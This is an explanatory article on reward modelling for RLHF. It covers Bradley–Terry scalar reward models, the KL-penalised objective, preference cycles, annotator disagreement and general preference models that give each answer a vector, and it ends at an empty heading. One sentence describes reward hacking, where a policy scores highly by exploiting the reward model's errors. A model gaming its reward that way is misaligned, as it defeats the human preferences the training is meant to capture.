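# Pairwise preference models and scalar Bradley–Terry reward models

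## What is a Bradley–Terry reward model?

A Bradley–Terry reward model reads a request and one candidate answer and outputs a single number that scores the answer's quality. Developers use these scores to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The language model being trained is usually called the *policy*, and the request is called the *prompt*. The design is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians who in 1952 published a formula for turning the strengths of two items into the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. Newer designs compare two answers directly or write out a judgement in words, but in October 2026 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* still described the Bradley–Terry kind as the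 standard architecture.

### Why training needs a learned judge

Some tasks can be checked automatically. A short program can compare the last line of an arithmetic answer with the known result, or run code against a set of tests. Most of what people ask a language model for has no such check. For example, no rule decides which of two condolence letters is better. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that outside a few well-defined domains, the criteria for judging a response are more varied and complex, and there is often no reference answer.

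One way round this is to pay people to write good answers and train the policy to imitate them. The usual recipe begins this way, with a stage called supervised fine-tuning. But good demonstrations are expensive, a fixed set of them does not adapt when users want something else, and nobody can write the single correct example of politeness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second reply.

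Training keeps only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer from that exchange. Even when annotators rate answers on a scale of 1 to 5, most developers keep only the direction of the preference, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Meta used the size of the rating gap to train Llama 2's reward model, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. A policy in training writes far more answers than annotators could read, so the reward model generalizes from a limited set of human comparisons to answers that no one has compared.

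In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed fitting a reward to human comparisons and then optimising a policy against it, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). Researchers at OpenAI applied this method to text summarisation in 2020. In 2022, the company's InstructGPT made the method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the normal way to finish training a chat model.

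### The training objective

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model from which training starts, typically the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

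The first term is the average score of the policy's answers, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy matches the starting model and grows as the policy shifts towards answers the starting model would rarely have given. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

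The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people want. A policy trained without it can score highly by exploiting the reward model's errors, a failure known as reward hacking. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give two further reasons: the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and makes the optimisation problem well-posed.

This objective has an exact solution:

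$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, equally likely at the start, with scores 2, 1 and −0.5, then with $\beta=1$ the best policy gives A 69% of the time, B 25% and C 6%. Halving $\beta$ raises A to 88% and lowers C to below 1%. With no penalty, the policy gives A every time. Raheja and Pochhi discuss this as "preference collapse", since such a policy ignores everyone who would have liked B. Real prompts have too many possible answers to compute $Z(x)$, so developers approximate the solution with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, which limits the size of each update.

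### From scores to preferences, and back

Bradley and Terry's model gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ to $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network's output, so the usual move is to write $p=e^{r}$ and let the score $r$ be any number. Dividing top and bottom by the first item's strength then gives

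$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. Only the gap between the two scores enters.

To fit the scores, developers look for the parameters under which the annotators' actual choices were most probable. That amounts to minimising, on average over the dataset,

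$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected answer. Some papers print the same loss as $\log\big(1+e^{\,r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)}\big)$. For the three answers above:

| Pair | Score gap | Probability that the first wins | Loss if the annotator chose the first | Loss if the annotator chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
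| B against C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| A against C | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.58 |

Training pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The size of the push is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If an annotator picks A over B, which the model assigned a probability of 0.73, the push is 0.27. If an annotator picks C over A, which the model assigned a probability of 0.08, the push is 0.92. Labels with a low probability under the model therefore move the scores most, and mistaken labels are often among them.

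A Bradley–Terry model can learn from annotators who disagree. If 73 of 100 people prefer A to B, the loss on those hundred labels is smallest when A's reward is about 1 higher than B's, so the gap between the rewards reflects the size of the majority. Disagreement also limits how well any model can predict individual choices. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling for some widely used preference test sets at 60 to 70% accuracy for this reason.

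In the table, A beats B at odds of about 2.7 to 1, and B beats C at about 4.5 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives the odds that A beats C, about 12 to 1. Two of the comparisons determine the third, so no set of scores can produce a preference cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Adding the same constant $k$ to every score for a prompt does not change the preference probabilities, because $(r_A+k)-(r_B+k)=r_A-r_B$. Scores of 102, 101 and 99.5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and −0.5. The constant can differ between prompts, since both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt. So we cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether an answer scoring 2 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1 on another. Liu, Shi and Sun recommend either fixing the zero point by convention or reading the scores only as rankings and comparisons. The constant also does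 not change which policy maximises the penalised objective, because the extra factor $e^{k/\beta}$ multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt and cancels with the same factor in $Z(x)$.

Multiplying the scores changes the preference probabilities. If A scores one point higher than B, doubling both scores raises the probability that A beats B from 0.73 to 0.88. Raheja and Pochhi call the reward "scale-free" because preferences depend only on score differences, but that is loose wording, since only the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

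Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that neural Bradley–Terry models converge, but argue that the Bradley–Terry formula is not necessary, since a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. They offer ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative. Their argument is sound when a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is weaker for the penalised objective, whose solution also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. At $\beta=1$, doubling the scores in the example raises A's share of the policy's answers from 69% to 88% without changing the ranking.

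### How the model computes a score

Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The model reads the prompt and the answer as a single text, and the new layer takes a weighted sum of the model's internal representation at the final token (a word or piece of a word). In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. Training runs the model on the chosen answer and the rejected answer, subtracts one score from the other and applies the loss. In practice the whole network learns, but if only the new layer did, this would be logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' final-token representations.

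Annotators often rank more than two answers at a time. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated, and shuffling them through the dataset made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses. Most developers also go through the data only once to avoid overfitting, although Malik et al. (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that further passes can help.

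### What "pairwise" can mean

People use the word "pairwise" for three separate properties of a reward model, and much confusion follows.

- **Training on pairs.** The developer fits the model to records of which of two answers somebody preferred.
- **Taking a pair as input.** The model reads both answers together, so what it makes of A can depend on B.
- **Outputting a verdict on a pair.** The model returns a winner, or a probability of winning, and gives neither answer a score of its own.

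A Bradley–Terry reward model has only the first property. Once trained, it scores one answer at a time, so A's score is 2 whether A is being compared with B, C or nothing. Anyone can convert the difference between two scores into a probability, but that calculation happens after the model has produced the scores.

Other designs combine the properties differently. PairRM, a small model from 2023, takes two answers together and outputs one number whose sign indicates the winner. DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues built at the Chinese company DeepSeek with Tsinghua University, can take two or more answers at once, but it gives each its own score from 1 to 10 instead of outputting a preference between them.

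Liu and colleagues classify reward models by the form of their output and by how they judge answers. A *scalar* model returns a number. A *generative* model writes a critique, from which a program extracts a score or a verdict. A *semi-scalar* model produces both text and a number; CLoud (2024), for example, writes a critique of an answer and then scores it. *Pointwise* judging gives each answer its own score, while *pairwise* judging selects the best of the answers given, nearly always two.

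| | Pointwise: a score for each answer | Pairwise: a choice between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Bradley–Terry reward model | PairRM |
| Semi-scalar | CLoud | A language model judge whose probability of writing a given verdict serves as the score |
| Generative | DeepSeek-GRM | LLM-as-a-Judge: a language model prompted to compare two answers and name the better one |

The Bradley–Terry model is in the pointwise column, though it is trained on pairs, because the table classifies models by what they do when they judge. A model's place in the table affects how developers can use it. A scalar model returns the same number every time it reads the same answer, so running it again gains nothing, whereas a generative model writes a different critique on each run and a developer can combine the results. A pairwise model needs at least two answers to compare. Liu and colleagues concede that generative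 models are much slower than scalar models of the same size, which discourages their use at scale during training.

A *generalist* reward model is meant to judge answers to any kind of request, from poetry to debugging. The similarly named *general* preference model, a design from 2024–25 that gives each answer a vector instead of a number, is named for the range of preferences it can represent, including cycles. A Bradley–Terry model trained on requests of every kind can be a generalist and still be unable to represent a cycle. A general preference model could represent cycles even if it were trained only on summaries, though it would not then be a generalist.

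### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test items on which a reward model ranks the answer marked as better above the alternatives. RewardBench (2024) has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, so guessing scores 50%. RewardBench 2 (2025) has 1,865 mostly new prompts in six domains. Its main task is to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

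Unlike the other five domains, Ties contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If the spread were larger, training would push a policy towards "red" over "green" harder than it pushed it away from a wrong answer. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, so percentages from the two are not comparable.

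A high RewardBench score also doesn't guarantee a good training signal. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Evan Frick and colleagues found that among the top reward models at the time, those with higher scores tended to produce worse policies.

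## Which preferences can no single score represent?

A single score cannot represent a preference cycle, although a developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to one. For example, on a single prompt, 70% of annotators might prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A.

### The best Bradley–Terry fit to a cycle

Let $d$ be the score gap for each pair in the direction of the majority: $r_A-r_B$, $r_B-r_C$ and $r_C-r_A$. With 70% of the labels going one way and 30% the other, the average loss on a pair is

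$$0.7\log(1+e^{-d})+0.3\log(1+e^{d})=\log(1+e^{-d})+0.3\,d.$$

The three gaps always sum to zero, so the $0.3d$ terms cancel in the total. The remaining terms are the same convex function of each gap, so the total is smallest when the gaps are equal, which means all three are zero. The best fit therefore gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, the same as for a model that has learned nothing. A model that could predict 70% for each pair would reach 0.611.

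Scores that get two of the directions right have a higher loss. Setting A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C matches the first two pairs exactly, but it predicts that 84% prefer A to C when only 30% do. The average loss rises to 0.859. No strict ranking can get all three directions right. The ranking ABC agrees with 57% of the individual choices, while 70% is attainable without a ranking.

The size of the majorities does not change the fit. If 99% of annotators held each preference in the cycle, the best Bradley–Terry loss would still be 0.693, while the attainable loss would fall to 0.056.

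Replacing the logistic function with another curve does not let a scalar model represent cyclic preferences. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that cycles are impossible in any model that gives each item one quality number and adds independent noise from the same distribution. General preference models avoid this limit by giving each answer a vector.

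The equal scores also depend on annotators comparing all three pairs equally often. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, point out that if one pairing in rock-paper-scissors is more common than the others, a Bradley–Terry fit produces an illusory ranking. Here is the 70% cycle again, with twice as many comparisons of A and B as of each other pair:

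| Preference | Share of annotators | Prediction, pairs equally common | Prediction, A–B twice as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 46% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 46% |

The fit now ranks A first, C second and B last, which reverses two of the three pairwise preferences. This happens because the best fit matches each answer's average win rate over the comparisons it appears in, not its result against any particular rival, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. A wins 57% of its comparisons in this dataset because most of them are against B.

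When preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores depend on which answers annotators saw. In RLHF, those answers usually come from some version of the policy, so collecting comparisons from a newer policy can change the scores of old answers even though no annotator has changed their mind. Munos and colleagues argue that a pairwise preference model avoids this problem because it learns each pair's probability separately. They concede that this holds only in the ideal case, and that with limited data a pairwise model also depends on what it was trained on.

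### Cycles from consistent people

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three annotators rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, best first. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

A single person's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose an annotator ranks three answers, from best to worst, ABC for accuracy, BCA for brevity and CAB for tone, and always picks the answer that is better on two of the three attributes. That annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Makhijani and Ugander base their model of cycles on this kind of majority vote between attributes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for cycles in a language model's choices.

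People who each rank three answers consistently can, as a group, produce a cycle in which every majority is two-thirds, but not one in which all three are larger. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three shares add up to at most 200%. The shares in the 70% cycle add up to 210%, so at least some of those annotators must have chosen in a circle themselves.

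When preferences form a balanced cycle, one person changing their ranking can also change the top-scoring answer. Suppose 34 people rank the answers ABC, 33 rank them BCA and 33 rank them CAB. A wins slightly more comparisons than the others and scores 0.013 above B, so a policy trained with no KL penalty gives A every time. If one person switches from ABC to BCA, the policy gives B every time. Munos and colleagues use a similar population to argue for Nash training, which would give each answer about a third of the time before and after the switch, but they compare it with reward maximisation without a penalty. The usual objective includes the penalty, and with $\beta=1$ it also gives each answer about a third of the time. The problem returns when the penalty is very weak. At $\beta=0.01$, the policy gives A 75% of the time.

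### What comparisons cannot reveal about annotators

The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores reflects the size of the majority. It carries no information about why the minority disagreed. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split between two answers fits at least three different situations:

| Situation | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People choose "no preference" if offered |
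|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie but has to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Most preference datasets contain only anonymous, forced choices, which supply just the first column of numbers. Collecting more of these choices does not help. Asking some annotators the same question twice reveals groups with opposing preferences, and letting annotators abstain reveals ties. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly finds that standard estimation methods cannot use anonymous comparisons to measure how much annotators differ, but can do so if the dataset links pairs of labels from the same person.

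The three situations call for different responses. A developer can average out random variation, but averaging the preferences of two firm camps produces a policy that suits neither, and a tie may mean that the policy should ask the user what they want. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data, so it is still unknown how often each situation causes real disagreements.

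Comparisons also fail to identify what types of annotator there are when each person contributes only one, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Their proof uses a population in which half the people have the opposite tastes to the other half. For example, suppose half would score a short, a medium and a long answer at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half would score them at −2, 0 and 2. The two halves cancel out, so every pair splits 50–50. A population that did not care about length would give the same data, however many people the developer asked.

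Asking each person to pick the best of three answers distinguishes the two populations. People who do not care about length choose each answer a third of the time. In the divided population, the short and long answers get 44% each and the medium one gets 12%. If scores are a weighted sum of known features, the answers vary enough, and some other conditions hold, one three-way choice from each of many people is enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes. Each person could instead compare many varied pairs, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features.

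Three-way choices helped only modestly in an experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues, who simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. They used a method that sorts annotators into types and trains a policy for each. On the two opposed personalities, the best policies trained on three-way choices ranked answers correctly 58% of the time, compared with 51.5% and 55% for the best policies trained on pairs. Policies trained with the personalities known in advance reached 76% and 77%.

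### How scores can mislead without a cycle

If there is no cycle and no exact tie, some set of scores puts every pair in the order the majority prefers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that this is the exact condition. But Bradley–Terry requires much more than the right order. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) set out a ladder of weaker conditions in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the conditions are as follows:

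| Share preferring A to C | What holds |
|---|---|
| Exactly 86% | Bradley–Terry fits all three pairs |
| 80% or more | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| 60% or more | Moderate stochastic transitivity |
| 50% or more | Weak stochastic transitivity |
| Below 50% | The preferences form a cycle |

Suppose 55% of people prefer A to C. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 would order every pair correctly. But the Bradley–Terry fit ranks C above B, because it depends on average win rates, and B's heavy loss to A lowers its average to 40%, compared with 42.5% for C. The fit predicts that 48% of people prefer B to C, when 60% do. So a reward model can get the order of two answers wrong even with unlimited data and no cycle in the majority preferences.

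Munos and colleagues go further and argue that scores can mislead even when Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. Suppose three answers, D, E and F, have strengths 1, 9 and 2. Their scores, the logarithms of the strengths, are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. E beats D 90% of the time and F 82% of the time, and F beats D 67% of the time. If the policy can give any answer, it should always give E, which has the highest score and usually beats each of the others.

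Now suppose that the policy must give D exactly twice as often as E. It can still give F as often as it likes, so it is really choosing between F and a mixture of two parts D to one part E. The mixture's average score is 2.20 / 3 = 0.73, slightly above F's 0.69, so maximising the average score means always giving the mixture. But F beats the mixture more often than not:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{11}=\tfrac{50}{99}\approx 50.5\%.$$

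The two aims diverge because E's high score raises the mixture's average every time E appears, while an easy win for E still counts as only one win. The margin here is tiny, but other numbers make it larger. If D, E and F have strengths of 1, 1,000 and 7, a mixture of 70% D and 30% E has a higher average score than F, yet F beats it 61% of the time.

The example depends entirely on the restriction. Munos and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty could impose it softly, but they use a two-step decision in which a strong penalty fixes only the split between D and E, and the standard objective has no such second step. Limited ability is a more natural source of the restriction. A policy that attempts a difficult proof, instead of giving the safe, partial answer F, might succeed a third of the time and write nonsense otherwise, and it cannot choose to make only the successful attempts.

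The example shows that a high average score and a high win rate are different goals. They go too far in concluding that maximising the score can conflict with any reasonable notion of optimising for preferences, because someone who badly needs the proof might reasonably prefer the policy that sometimes finds it.

### How common are cycles?

The classic evidence is Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*, which reported cycles in repeated choices between gambles. Gambles with larger prizes had lower chances of winning. Participants tended to ignore small differences in the chances and take the larger prize, but when the difference was large, they took the better chance. Tversky had selected these participants because a preliminary session suggested they would choose this way, so the study could show that cycles exist but not how common they are.

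In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data, along with data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that much of it was consistent with transitive preferences. They mainly argued that a person's ranking can vary from one occasion to the next. Someone who ranks three options ABC, BCA and CAB equally often will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, without ever holding a cyclic preference. Varying transitive rankings can be ruled out only if these three shares add up to more than 200%, by more than chance would explain.

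The dispute has continued. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and colleagues, used an index to label participants intransitive. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that the index was not based on a model of choice, and they reclassified the participants using formal statistical criteria. A recent review, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, cites Regenwetter's work for the conclusion that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce.

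Random variation alone produces many apparent cycles. Suppose a person's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with A preferred to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C 84% of the time. If that person compares each pair once, the three choices form a cycle 15% of the time. If the person is indifferent between all three answers and picks at random, they form a cycle 25% of the time. A raw count of cycles is therefore weak evidence of intransitive preferences unless annotators repeat their comparisons. Okahara and colleagues add that such counts do not reliably rise as preferences become less transitive.

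There seems to be no published measurement of how often human preferences between language model answers form true cycles. Papers that propose alternatives to Bradley–Terry tend to assume that cycles matter. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) supports the idea with an analogy to the board game Stratego, in which the low-ranking spy can capture the top-ranking marshal. It hypothesizes that people agree on a hierarchy for qualities such as truthfulness but form cycles over style and brevity. That is plausible, but the analogy doesn't show how often such cycles occur.

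Most preference datasets cannot reveal a preference cycle. Detecting one requires at least three answers to the same prompt, with every pair compared. In a typical chat dataset, a user compares only two answers to their own prompt. When annotators rank several answers at once, as they did for InstructGPT, the pairs taken from each ranking cannot form a cycle.

Large datasets do not necessarily solve this. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between answers to long-form questions, but it tests transitivity on AI judges. Nearly all of the human preferences come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one answer counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still received a higher score. The preferred answer always has the higher score, so these preferences cannot form a cycle either.

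Data cleaning can remove cycles too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that human preferences are often intransitive, but it treats cycles in the training data as inconsistencies, and corrects or down-weights labels that contradict a trusted reward model. That model is itself scalar, so at least one label in every cycle contradicts it, whether the cycle comes from careless labelling or real preferences. Compared with human annotation alone, the full procedure, which combines human and AI labelling, raised agreement with human judgements from 81% to 93% on objective questions and from 76% to 84% on subjective ones, so some of what it removed was probably error.

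If three annotators each rank three answers at random, their majority preferences form a cycle 5.6% of the time. With very many annotators, the figure is about 9%, and it rises with the number of answers. Real annotators share many tastes, which should make cycles rarer. In a large random population, every pair is also close to an even split, so a scalar model that predicts 50% for each pair is almost exactly right.

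Cycles may also occur mostly among answers of similar quality. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) suggests that Condorcet's paradox may apply to items ranked close together but not to those ranked far apart. If so, a scalar model can still separate good answers from bad ones, and cycles would matter mostly late in training, when a policy's answers to a prompt are all about equally good.

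Evidence of strong cycles in other fields may not carry over to comparisons of written answers. Spearing and colleagues found that a model allowing cycles predicted American League baseball games better than Bradley–Terry in all nine seasons they studied. But a baseball team can change its strategy to suit its opponent, while a written answer stays the same whatever it is compared with.

A direct test on language model answers would be fairly simple to run. The same annotators would compare every pair among three or more answers to a prompt, then repeat the comparisons after a delay, and could state no preference for any pair. The repeats would show random variation, the no-preference option would show ties, and analyzing each annotator separately would distinguish people whose own choices form a cycle from consistent people who disagree with one another.

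## How does a general preference model work?

A general preference model (GPM) gives each answer a vector (a list of numbers) and computes the preference between two answers from their vectors. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design so that a model could represent preference cycles without processing every pair of answers together. Like a Bradley–Terry model, a GPM trains on pairs and processes one answer at a time. But it outputs only preferences between two answers, so an answer has no score of its own.

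*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who used it in the early 1980s to extend utility theory to cyclic preferences.

### From two vectors to a preference

In the smallest GPM, each answer gets two numbers. If answer A has the vector $(a_1,a_2)$ and answer B has $(b_1,b_2)$, the score for the pair is

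$$s(A\succ B)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1,$$

and the probability that A is preferred is $\sigma(s)$. The score plays the same role as the difference $r_A-r_B$ in a Bradley–Terry model.

Swapping the two answers flips the sign of the score, giving $b_1a_2-b_2a_1$. Since $\sigma(-s)=1-\sigma(s)$, a GPM that gives A a 70% chance of beating B always gives B a 30% chance of beating A. An answer compared with itself scores zero, which means 50%. Both properties hold for any vectors, so the model does not have to learn them. They are not guaranteed for a model that takes both answers as a single text. Developers shuffle the order of the answers when training such a model, but Zhang and colleagues note that the order still affects the output.

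Geometrically, the score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A's vector to B's. So A beats every answer whose vector lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own, and loses to every answer whose vector lies less than half a turn clockwise. For vectors of fixed length, the preference is strongest at a quarter-turn. Two answers tie if their vectors point in the same or opposite directions.

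Zhang and colleagues write the score with a matrix, which they call the skew-symmetric preference operator:

$$R=\begin{bmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad s(A\succ B)=\langle R\,v_A,\;v_B\rangle.$$

Multiplying by $R$ rotates A's vector a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The inner product, written with angle brackets, measures how far B's vector points in that new direction. "Skew-symmetric" means that reflecting the matrix across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry, which is why swapping the answers reverses the score. Zhang and colleagues prove that any linear operator with this score-reversing property that also preserves lengths must be this one, up to a choice of axes. Some of their formulas have the opposite sign, but this makes no difference in practice because the model can learn mirror-image vectors.

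Larger GPMs give each answer $2k$ numbers, arranged in $k$ pairs. Each pair of numbers contributes its own score, and the total is a weighted sum:

$$s(A\succ B\mid x)=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{2l-1}b_{2l}-a_{2l}b_{2l-1}\big).$$

The weights $\lambda_l(x)$ are never negative and depend only on the prompt $x$, so swapping the two answers still flips the sign of every term and of the total. Zhang and colleagues tested vectors of two, four, six and eight numbers.

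### How the model computes the vectors

As with a Bradley–Terry model, developers start from an existing language model that reads the prompt and one answer. A new layer turns the representation at the final token into $2k$ numbers instead of one. A second new component, the eigenvalue scale gate, reads only the prompt and outputs the $k$ weights. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(s/0.1)$, where $s$ is the score of the chosen answer against the rejected one. Apart from the division by 0.1, this is the Bradley–Terry loss with $s$ in place of the difference between two rewards.

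The model also rescales each answer's vector to length 1, which bounds the scores and makes training more stable. With weights of 1, no score can exceed 1, so the predicted probability that one answer is preferred can't exceed $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. Dividing the score by 0.1 raises the limit to 10, which allows near-certain predictions. Zhang and colleagues report that the unit-length constraint consistently helps models with the gate, but their results are mixed. On RewardBench, removing the constraint lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter GPM at all four vector sizes but raised that of a 2-billion-parameter GPM at three of the four.

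To compare $K$ answers, a GPM runs the language model $K$ times, once per answer, and stores the vectors. Comparing each pair then takes only a few multiplications. A model that takes two answers together as input must run once for every pair. For 16 answers, this model needs 120 runs, or 240 if the developer tries both orders, while the GPM needs 16. However, because a GPM processes each answer separately, it cannot use a disagreement between two answers as a clue that one contains an error.

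Zhang and colleagues suggest that each pair of numbers can come to track a different quality, such as helpfulness, correctness or style, and that the gate adjusts the importance of each quality to the prompt. Umer and colleagues trained a GPM with three pairs of numbers and describe the pairs as roughly tracking helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. These labels are interpretations, because the training loss doesn't tie any pair to a named quality. When two pairs have equal weights, a suitable rotation can even mix their numbers without changing any preference.

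### A cycle of three answers

Suppose three answers have vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=(-0.5,\;0.866),\qquad C=(-0.5,\;-0.866).$$

With a weight of 1 and no division by 0.1, the scores are:

| Pair | Calculation | Score | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) | 0.866 | 70.4% |
| B against C | (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) | 0.866 | 70.4% |
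| C against A | (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 | 0.866 | 70.4% |

The vectors for the three answers are each a third of a turn anticlockwise from the one before, so each answer beats the next and the last beats the first. If each of these wins has a probability of 70%, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts 50% for every pair.

Dividing the scores by 0.1, as in training, would turn 70.4% into 99.98%. Moving the vectors cannot fix this, because when each answer is a two-number vector of length 1, a cycle with three equal preferences requires angles of exactly 120 degrees. The gate therefore has to reduce the strength of the cycle, and a weight of about 0.098 brings the preferences back to 70%.

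### Bradley–Terry as a special case

A GPM becomes a Bradley–Terry model if each answer's vector is $(r,c)$, where $r$ is its reward and $c$ is a positive constant shared by all the answers. The score is then

$$s(A\succ B)=r_A\,c-c\,r_B=c\,(r_A-r_B).$$

With $c=1$, this equals the difference between the rewards. The earlier answers with rewards 2, 1 and −0.5 have the vectors $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-0.5,1)$, and their pairwise scores are still 1, 1.5 and 2.5. All the vectors end on the same horizontal line, so they lie within half a turn of one another and cannot form a cycle.

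These vectors have lengths 2.24, 1.41 and 1.12, so they violate the unit-length constraint. Shrinking each to length 1 keeps the ranking but changes the scores to 0.32, 0.95 and 1.00. In a Bradley–Terry model, the score of A against C must equal the sum of the other two, which is no longer true here. So a two-number GPM, as Zhang and colleagues built it, does not strictly contain the Bradley–Terry model.

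It can come very close, though, if all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The sine of the angle between any two is then almost equal to the angle itself, and angles, unlike sines, add up. Multiplying the tiny scores by a large weight brings them to the right size. With four numbers per answer, a GPM can match any bounded set of rewards exactly. The second pair of numbers brings each vector up to length 1 and adds nothing to the score as long as it points the same way for every answer.

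### How many numbers does an answer need?

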